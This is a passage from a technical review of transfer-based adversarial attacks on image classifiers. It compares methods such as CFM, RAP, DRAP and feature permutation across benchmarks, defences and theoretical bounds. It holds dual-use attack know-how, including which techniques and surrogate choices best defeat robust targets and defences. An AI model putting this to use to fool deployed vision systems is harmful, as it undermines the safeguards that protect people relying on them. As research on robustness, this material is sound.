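Against four of the five defences, CFM almost never produced the chosen label, succeeding on 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained network, 0.0% against randomised smoothing, 0.5% against NRP and 0.8% against DiffPure. SASD-WS, the Bayesian attack and even L2T did little better. OPS did much better, succeeding on 36.3% to 48.8% of images against these four defences. Strangely, it did worse on undefended networks such as VGG-16 (19.7%). Its images may contain the kind of large, recognisable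 features that robust networks rely on, but the benchmark does not test this.

### Categories and computing cost

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different categories. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and testing how well attacks from different categories work together. An attacker can combine feature mixing with random resizing and an ensemble, so L2T's lead over CFM does not mean they should choose image transformations over feature mixing.

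Comparing attacks only within their category can still be unfair. DHF and ILPD both mix in clean features, yet the benchmark puts DHF among model-related attacks and ILPD among attacks with new objectives. DHF and AWT share a category but require very different amounts of computation. At its published settings, AWT computes over 400 gradients in a ten-step attack, while the momentum attack computes ten.

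Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent attacks improve by averaging more gradients, and they ask researchers to report how much computation they use. But their tables give success rates without running times. The tables also don't show whether AWT would still beat DHF if DHF averaged 40 random variants at each step. Extra samples had helped ghost networks only slightly, so they might not close the 25-point gap.

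The time and memory an ensemble needs also depend on how the attacker uses it. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* measured both for a momentum attack on four networks. Attacking all four at every step took 5.4 minutes and 18.4 GB of memory, with an average success rate of 45.2% over eight targets. Attacking two of the four at each step took 3.1 minutes and 11.2 GB, and the average fell only to 44.4%. A conventional ensemble may therefore be a less computationally demanding alternative to self-ensembles than it first appears, provided that the attacker already has the trained networks.

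File format can change the results too. Many papers test adversarial images as floating-point numbers, but a real attacker usually has to save the image as a file, which rounds pixel values to integers. Wang and colleagues advise saving the images in a standard format before testing them.

### How the surrogate changes the ranking

Newer weights for the same network architecture can change the results. Wang and colleagues note that the latest published ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend using them. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM reached 21.6% on ViT in their benchmark, compared with 4.3% in Byun and colleagues' tests at the same limit and number of steps. The newer weights may explain the difference, although the two groups may also have used different versions of ViT.

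The ranking of methods can also change. In the older *TransferAttack* results, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, DHF and PGN performed about equally on the four transformers, averaging 49.2% and 49.5%. In the 2026 results, with ResNet-50, DHF averaged 40.5% and PGN 67.3%. Other details of the tests may have changed too, but a new gap of 27 points suggests that results from one surrogate are weak evidence of which method is better.

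ILPD also behaved differently in the two versions. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it fooled the surrogate on 70.6% of images and ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-50 on 68.0% each. The momentum attack fooled ResNet-18 every time but the other two on only 42.9% and 46.3% of images. ILPD barely overfitted to ResNet-18, but it failed to fool that model on nearly a third of images. When ResNet-50 was the surrogate, ILPD rarely failed on it, with a success rate of 97.9%.

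Another benchmark, *BlackboxBench* (2023), covered 30 transfer attacks. It ranked the Bayesian attack first for targeted attacks and SIA, an image-transformation method, first for untargeted ones. The Bayesian attack has therefore done well in two separate comparisons, which most other methods that vary the surrogate have not yet done.

### Ensembles in harder settings

*TransferBench* (NeurIPS 2025) mainly tests ensemble attacks that also query the target, but it includes baselines that do not use the target's outputs to refine the image. It covers 15 attacks and 11 target models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

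According to the *TransferBench* slides, earlier papers on these attacks used from 3 to 20 surrogates, which makes their success rates hard to compare. *TransferBench* fixes the surrogates for each of three scenarios. The surrogates are similar to the target in the homogeneous scenario and come from different architectural families in the heterogeneous one. The third scenario uses similar surrogates but a robust target.

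In *TransferBench*, the choice of surrogates mattered more than the choice of attack. Success was high when the surrogates came from the target's own model family and dropped sharply when they came from other families, where the specialised methods did worse than the simple baselines. Adjusting the ensemble in response to the target's answers never beat plain averaging, even when the averaging attack used its queries only to check whether an image had worked.

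These results do not include ghost networks or other self-ensembles, but they suggest that such methods should have trouble when the surrogate is a ResNet-50 and the target is a transformer, because all variants of a ResNet-50 belong to one family. LGV fits this prediction in the 2026 benchmark, with success rates of 97.2% on VGG-16 and 28.0% on ViT. The Bayesian attack fits it less well because it still reached 53.7% on ViT. The method clearly matters too, since the 2026 attacks that started from ResNet-50 had very different success rates on the same targets. Similarity may have dominated in *TransferBench* partly because its attacks differ mainly in how they combine surrogates and use queries, and neither does much to improve a poor surrogate.

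### Robust targets and robust surrogates

Success rates against robust targets are easy to misread because they can include errors the attack didn't cause. In the 2026 benchmark, the adversarially trained network misclassified 41.6% of images from ghost networks, 41.3% from MUP and 43.4% from the plain ensemble. An attack that fooled ViT only 14.2% of the time still scored 40.2% against this network. The similar figures suggest that the network gets roughly 40% of these images wrong without any attack. The group chose images that most of its models classified correctly, so the defences can still make mistakes on them.

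If that estimate is right, ghost networks fooled the adversarially trained network on only about 3% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly. The Bayesian attack fooled it on about 14% and DRA on about half. Targeted attacks avoid this problem because a network's ordinary mistakes rarely give the label the attacker chose, which may be why their scores on the same network are so close to zero. *BlackboxBench* deals with the problem by counting an untargeted attack as successful only if it changes the target's prediction.

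Other evaluations also find robust targets difficult to attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that the most advanced black-box attacks, which cannot see inside the target, struggle even against simple adversarially trained models. Models built to resist strong attacks by someone who can see their weights were also better at resisting black-box attacks. *TransferBench* also treats attacks on robust models as an open problem.

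The surrogate's training seems to explain much of the difficulty. *RobustBlack* found that success depends significantly on how well the surrogate's robustness matches the target's. Randomly altering an ordinary ResNet-50 produces many variants, but none has learned the features that adversarial training favours. This could explain why ghost networks, MUP and DHF all helped against ordinary networks but made almost no difference against the adversarially trained one.

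Awad and colleagues tested how robust surrogates affect transfer across architectures. They generated attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained (robust) versions of four small networks, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny, and tested them on both versions of eight larger architectures. Attacks from robust surrogates transferred better, both from one convolutional network to another and between convolutional networks and transformers. When the surrogate and target were both robust, the target's accuracy fell to 9.0% between convolutional networks and to 12.0% between transformers.

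The targets' mistakes on clean images also lower these accuracies, and adversarial training tends to increase such mistakes. They cannot explain the whole effect, because the same robust targets were far more accurate against attacks from ordinary surrogates. Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training gives different networks similar robust features and therefore a shared weakness.

Against a robust target, an attacker would probably gain more from switching to a robust surrogate than from adding variation to an ordinary one. An attacker can also combine the two, since CFM still helped considerably when Byun and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate.

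## Why simulated variation helps: the explanations tested, 2022 to 2026

Altering the surrogate during an attack could help for three reasons. The altered copies may resemble real targets, so an image that fools the copies also tends to fool a target. The alterations may steer the attack towards flat regions, where the loss changes so slowly that small differences between networks hardly matter. Or the alterations may only stop the attack from relying on a few of the surrogate's features or weights, which a target may not share.

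These explanations lead to different predictions. If resemblance is the cause, realistic variants should work better than equally strong unrealistic ones, and variants that imitate one kind of target should help most against that kind. If flatness is the cause, an attacker should gain about as much by searching for flat regions directly, without changing the surrogate. If reliance is the cause, almost any change that removes part of what the attack depends on should help, however unrealistic, as long as the surrogate can still guide the attack.

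The explanations overlap. Adding random noise to the weights and removing weights at random both add a curvature term to the average loss, so an attack that relies less on individual weights also ends up in a flatter region. Chen and colleagues justify their weight changes by both flatness and resemblance. The poor result from a single fixed ghost network also fits all three explanations, because one damaged network is a poor sample of targets and the attack can overfit to it.

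### Flat regions without variants

One test of flatness is to seek it with an unmodified surrogate. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, did this by perturbing only the image. At each step, their method, RAP, finds a change to the current adversarial image that hinders the attack as much as possible. It adds this "reverse" perturbation temporarily and updates the image so that the attack works anyway. For a targeted attack, the objective is

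minimise over d: the maximum over n of L(f(x + d + n), y_target)

where no pixel of d exceeds ε and no pixel of the reverse perturbation n exceeds a second limit, ε_n. The attacker discards n after each step.

Qin and colleagues reason that a slight change in the surrogate's weights can raise the attack's loss a lot if the image sits in a sharp minimum of that loss, but less if the minimum is flat. This assumes that flatness around the image also protects against changes in the weights. To check that RAP finds flatter regions, they moved finished adversarial images in random directions and plotted the loss on ResNet-50. The loss changed less around RAP's images than around images from the same attacks without RAP.

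The main tests used 1,000 images, 400 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. RAP worked better when it started after 100 ordinary steps, once the image had some effect on the surrogate. The table shows this version with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The combined attack uses momentum, random resizing and small shifts of the image.

| Attack | Target | Without RAP | With RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, momentum | DenseNet-121 | 85.8% | 96.1% |
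| Untargeted, momentum | Inception v3 | 50.3% | 77.4% |
| Untargeted, combined | ViT | 27.9% | 42.7% |
| Targeted, combined | DenseNet-121 | 74.9% | 88.5% |
| Targeted, combined | Inception v3 | 10.9% | 33.2% |
| Targeted, combined | ViT | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Adding RAP to a stronger attack also raised targeted success on Google Cloud Vision from 232 to 342 of 500 images. An attacker can therefore gain a lot without varying the surrogate, although targeted attacks on ViT still almost always failed. The gains depended on the surrogate. With VGG-16, success on ResNet-50 stayed at about 54% when RAP was added to the plain iterative attack.

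Flatness less clearly explains why RAP works. In most tests, ε_n was 16/255, the same as the limit on the attack, so the reverse perturbation could undo the attack completely (n = −d gives back the clean image). Because the clean image is in this neighbourhood, no adversarial image can have a low loss throughout it unless the clean image has a low loss too. Transfer also generally improved as ε_n grew from 2/255 to 12/255 or more, although a much smaller flat region should be enough to cover small differences between models. RAP may therefore work partly as Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) and ILPD seem to, by making the attack succeed against resistance.

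### When flatness and transfer come apart

Flatness alone cannot make an image transfer, because a clean image that the surrogate classifies confidently can also lie in a flat region. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) calls it a significant challenge to flatten the loss while keeping the attack strong. The useful comparison is between images that all fool the surrogate but differ in flatness.

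*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared attack methods and found a very strong correlation between flatness and transfer. It measured the loss in a small region around each adversarial image, and the standard deviation of the loss predicted transfer better than its slope did. However, the methods differ in more than the flatness of their images, so the correlation alone doesn't show that flatness improves transfer.

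The paper that introduced PGN, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), acknowledged that the link had experimental support but no theory. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, then derived a limit on how much an image's loss can change between surrogate and target:

average squared change in loss ≤ model difference + slope term + curvature term

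The model difference depends on how much the two networks' losses and loss gradients differ on clean images. The slope term grows with the squared gradient of the surrogate's log-probability at the adversarial image, and the curvature term grows with the sizes of that log-probability's second derivatives. The slope at an image can be zero while the curvature is high, so a small slope does not guarantee a small change in loss. Fan and colleagues conclude that flatter adversarial examples do not necessarily transfer better.

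Their conclusion depends on a narrow definition of flatness, which counts only the slope at the image. A loss that stays nearly constant across a whole neighbourhood must also have limited curvature, so the theorem leaves open whether broad flat regions help. Their own attack suggests that they do. It penalises the length of the gradient at ten random points around the image, which discourages both slope and curvature. Fan and colleagues fooled ViT on 93.5% of images and Swin on 91.0% from an unmodified ResNet-50 at 16/255, compared with 62.6% and 60.8% for RAP. Their tests seem easier than most, since the plain momentum attack already fooled ViT 43.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% in the 2026 benchmark. Even so, smoothing the loss around the image gave a large advantage without any variants.

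Flatness in the surrogate's weights is a less reliable guide to transfer, because most of the networks that Gubri and colleagues saved for LGV were flatter than the original network but worse surrogates. Flatness around the image therefore has more experimental support, although parameter perturbation affects flatness in the weights more directly.

### A bound for flat regions over diverse surrogates

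Zheng and colleagues brought flatness and resemblance into one bound. Let R_T be the expected failure rate of an adversarial image x̂ on the targets, and R_S its failure rate on the K surrogates that the attacker has. With high probability over the choice of surrogates,

R_T(x̂) ≤ R_S(x̂) + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂·r + E

sharpness = (maximum of R_S(x̂ + e) over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ) − R_S(x̂)

The sharpness term measures how much worse the attack can get when the image moves slightly. D is the discrepancy between the distributions of targets and surrogates, measured only on images whose failure rate on the surrogates is at most r. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how one measures the discrepancy, and E allows for having only K surrogates.

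In the simplest version, D is the largest difference between the average failure rates on targets and on surrogates, c₁ is at most 1, and the c₂ term disappears. Surrogates then resemble the targets if they are vulnerable, on average, to the same adversarial images, even if their weights and architecture differ.

An attacker cannot use either bound to predict how well an image will transfer. CORTA's bound covers only networks close to the surrogate, while Zheng and colleagues' bound covers any distribution of targets but includes D, which the attacker cannot measure. E also makes their bound too large to be informative. It is at least 2.8 with the 200 surrogates and settings of their main test, and a failure rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what affects transfer than for guaranteeing a result.

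#### The attack and its ablations

To reduce the discrepancy, Zheng and colleagues chose convolutional and transformer-like surrogates, each in ordinary and adversarially trained versions. They fine-tuned five such networks for 40 epochs at constant learning rates and saved each one after every epoch, much as LGV does. Their attack, DRAP, uses a different saved network at each step and calculates a separate reverse perturbation for it.

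In untargeted attacks at 4/255, DRAP averaged 46.2% over 31 targets, compared with 25.4% for RAP and 45.1% for SIA, an image-transformation attack. SIA did better than DRAP against ordinary targets but worse against robust ones. The competing attacks used only the five original networks, so DRAP's advantage includes the benefit of 200 fine-tuned surrogates.

Two ablations tested the effects of flatness and surrogate choice separately. One removed the reverse perturbations, and the other removed all surrogates of the same type as the target.

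| Type of target | Full attack | No reverse perturbation | No surrogates of the target's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 80.2% | 77.7% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary transformer-like | 42.6% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| Robust convolutional | 24.9% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| Robust transformer-like | 20.2% | 20.0% | 16.6% |

For ordinary convolutional targets, removing surrogates of the same type weakened the attack far more than no longer seeking flatness. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because removing those surrogates took away two of the five architectures. For ordinary transformer-like targets, the two changes weakened the attack about equally.

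The small effect of the reverse perturbations is weak evidence against the flatness explanation. DRAP builds each one in five steps of 0.01/255, so it can change a pixel by at most 0.05/255, which is 1/80 of the attack's limit. RAP allowed reverse perturbations as large as the attack's. Attacking 40 saved versions of each network may also already lead to flat regions, leaving less for an explicit search to add.

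### Making a convolutional network more like a transformer

DRAP's surrogates include real transformers, but most simulated variation starts from one convolutional network. The resemblance explanation therefore needs evidence that altering such a network can make it act more like another kind of network. Wu and Luo (2025) tried to do this in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*.

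Wu and Luo argue that attacks from convolutional networks fail on transformers because a convolutional layer combines information from nearby positions, while a transformer's attention can connect any two parts of the picture. Their Feature Permutation Attack rearranges values within some channels before a chosen convolutional layer, so the layer receives information from elsewhere in the picture. The rearrangement changes from step to step and needs no extra arithmetic. Attacking 5,000 images took at most 4.3 minutes, compared with 4.2 for the plain iterative attack.

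The attack has two versions:

1. Random permutation shuffles all the positions within a channel. It affects 6% of the channels on average and comes after the fifth convolutional block.
2. Neighbour permutation swaps each value with one of its four neighbours. It affects 30% of the channels on average and comes after the second block.

Wu and Luo tested both on ResNet-50 in untargeted attacks with 50 steps and a limit of 8/255. The targets included three MLPs, which use fully connected layers to combine information across the image. The published overall averages do not match the results for individual targets, so the averages in the table are calculated from the individual results.

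| Attack | Seven convolutional targets | Four transformers | Three MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 34.3% | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 55.4% | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Skip Gradient Method | 53.3% | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Random permutation | 50.1% | 16.1% | 19.0% |
| Neighbour permutation | 60.4% | 25.5% | 30.8% |

Some of these results support the resemblance explanation. Neighbour permutation beat the best of eight competing attacks by 5 points on convolutional targets, 14 on transformers and 15 on MLPs, so its advantage was largest on the networks it was meant to imitate. Random permutation did worse than resizing on convolutional targets but better on transformers and MLPs.

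Random permutation did 9 points worse than neighbour permutation on transformers, which is evidence against long-range connections as the reason for the gain. Random permutation creates such connections, while neighbour permutation moves most values by a single position. The two versions also differ in depth and in how many channels they change. Wu and Luo report that random permutation worked well only when it affected few channels, and they think that shuffling more channels destroys the structure of the features.

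Wu and Luo say that neighbour permutation makes the surrogate behave more like a transformer, but they did not measure whether it does. A simpler explanation for its success is that swapping neighbours changes the exact position of fine details, so the attack cannot rely on the surrogate detecting a pattern at one precise point. A transformer that divides the picture into patches is unlikely to respond to such details in the same way as the surrogate.

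### How close the variants are to real targets

None of the attack papers discussed here fully measures the distance between its variants and a range of real targets. The ghost network experiments measured how much the variants differed from one another, not how closely they resembled real targets, and Li and colleagues used only VGG-19s when they compared gradients for ILPD.

Studies of unmodified networks are also inconclusive. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when images with similar features in one network also have similar features in the other. They correlated CKA with transfer success for 14 kinds of attack and found that similarity did not consistently predict success for any of them.

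Klause and Bunzel's test had little chance of finding a relationship between similarity and transfer. The similarity scores ran only from 0.32 to 0.57, and eight of the attacks had average transfer rates between 92% and 94%, with a standard deviation of about three points. A decision tree predicted transfer accurately for some attacks, but those attacks' success rates hardly varied, so always guessing the same rate would also have been close. They also tested only whole, unmodified networks.

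Agreement between features may be the wrong thing to measure. Zheng and colleagues' discrepancy compares how often the same adversarial images fail on two sets of networks. An experimenter with access to the targets could estimate this discrepancy for ghost networks, CFM or RaPA, and check whether their variants are closer to the targets than the original surrogate is.

### Attacks that depend on a network's own features

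The reliance explanation assumes that an attack can exploit something in the surrogate that other networks do not share, even when they solve the same task. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows an extreme case of this by changing a network's features directly instead of changing the image.

Suppose that a network computes features φ(x) and scores them with weights w, so its output is w·φ(x). A second network transforms the features by an invertible matrix and adjusts its weights to compensate:

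φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw

The two networks give the same output for every image, because w′·φ′(x) = w·φ(x), so any adversarial image affects them equally. But adding the same change r to the features of both changes the first network's output by w·r and the second's by w·(Qr), which is generally different.

In the simplest case, each network has two features, and the first network outputs its first feature. The second network stores the same features in the opposite order and outputs its second. Adding 1 to the first feature in each network raises the first network's output by 1 but does not change the second's.

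Gupta and colleagues also analyze the case where Q is a random rotation or reflection and r is the most effective change of its length against the first network. The effect on the second network, divided by the effect on the first, has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/H, where H is the number of features, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 512 features, as in the last layer of a standard ResNet-18, the effect on the second network is typically about 3.5% as large as on the first. CKA ignores rotations and reflections, so it would rate the two networks as identical even though the attack on features fails to transfer.

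#### The image-classifier experiment

To test this on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They took 20 images from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They added the perturbation to the pixels or to the features at one of four layers, and optimised it on one, three, five or seven networks.

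Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on those used to build them, or slightly less well. Feature perturbations succeeded on the networks used to build them but transferred little or not at all, except in the first layer, where they occasionally transferred to some extent. This may be because early features differ less between networks. Using more networks or a larger perturbation limit did not help.

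The pixel attacks may have been unusually easy, because even the smallest perturbation limit was 0.25, about four times the usual 16/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The large limits do not explain why the feature attacks failed to transfer, since those attacks worked well on the networks used to build them.

#### Why feature mixing is different

This result does not contradict CFM or CORTA, because both still optimise the image. Write h for the layers before the change and g for the layers after it. An attack on the representation looks for a change r that makes g(h(x) + r) give the wrong label, and then adds r to the target's features. Feature mixing looks for a change d to the image that makes

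g( (1 − α) · h(x + d) + α · h(x_clean) )

give the wrong label, where x_clean is the image that supplies the clean features. The attacker then discards the mixture and gives the target only the picture x + d. The target computes its own features from that picture, so its features do not have to line up with the surrogate's.

The theorem's two networks show the difference exactly. If α is a single number, mixing the features before the final weights gives

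w′·[(1 − α)φ′(x + d) + αφ′(x_clean)] = w·[(1 − α)φ(x + d) + αφ(x_clean)]

because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. Both networks also have the same loss and image gradient under mixing, even though their features differ. This is not generally true when each channel has its own ratio, as in CFM, because the outcome then depends on how a network divides information between channels. In CFM's ablation, however, a single ratio worked almost as well, so this dependence on the surrogate's channels seems to matter little.

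The theorem supports part of the reliance explanation, namely that a feature can be important in one network and have no counterpart at the same place in another. CFM's gain from an image's own clean features also favours reliance over resemblance, because those features do not simulate another network. RaPA's pruning test is consistent with reliance too, but neither result rules out flatness.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

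An experimenter could separate the explanations by taking one ResNet-50 as the surrogate, choosing targets from several families and measuring three things for each attack:

1. Resemblance: apply a fixed set of image changes, made on networks outside the test, and record how much each change raises the loss on the variants and on the targets. Variants that resemble the targets should respond to the same changes.
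2. Flatness: move each finished adversarial image slightly in many directions and record how much the loss varies on the unmodified surrogate.
3. Reliance: remove the surrogate's most important weights for each adversarial image and record how often the attack still works. Doing the same for clean images would show how much any prediction depends on its most important weights.

If the variants predict the targets' responses no better than the original ResNet-50 does, their resemblance to the targets cannot be the reason they help. Otherwise, the experimenter would need to change each property while holding the other two as constant as possible.

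| Property to change | How to change it | What to keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Attack the variants that respond most like the targets, then those that respond least like them | Accuracy of the variants, flatness and reliance |
| Flatness | Penalise the gradient around the image by different amounts, using one fixed surrogate | Loss on the surrogate and reliance |
| Reliance | Choose between images whose success depends on a few weights or on many | Loss on the surrogate and flatness |

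If transfer improves in only one of these comparisons, the property varied in that comparison is the likely cause. The reliance comparison is the hardest to set up, because removing reliance on a few weights usually flattens the loss too. The experimenter could generate many adversarial images from each photograph and compare pairs with equal total curvature, where one image's curvature comes from a few weights and the other's from many.

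Tests should give every attack the same number of gradients and a small perturbation limit, such as 4/255. They should also report results separately for each family of targets, because resemblance could matter most for other convolutional networks, while flatness or reliance could matter more for transformers.
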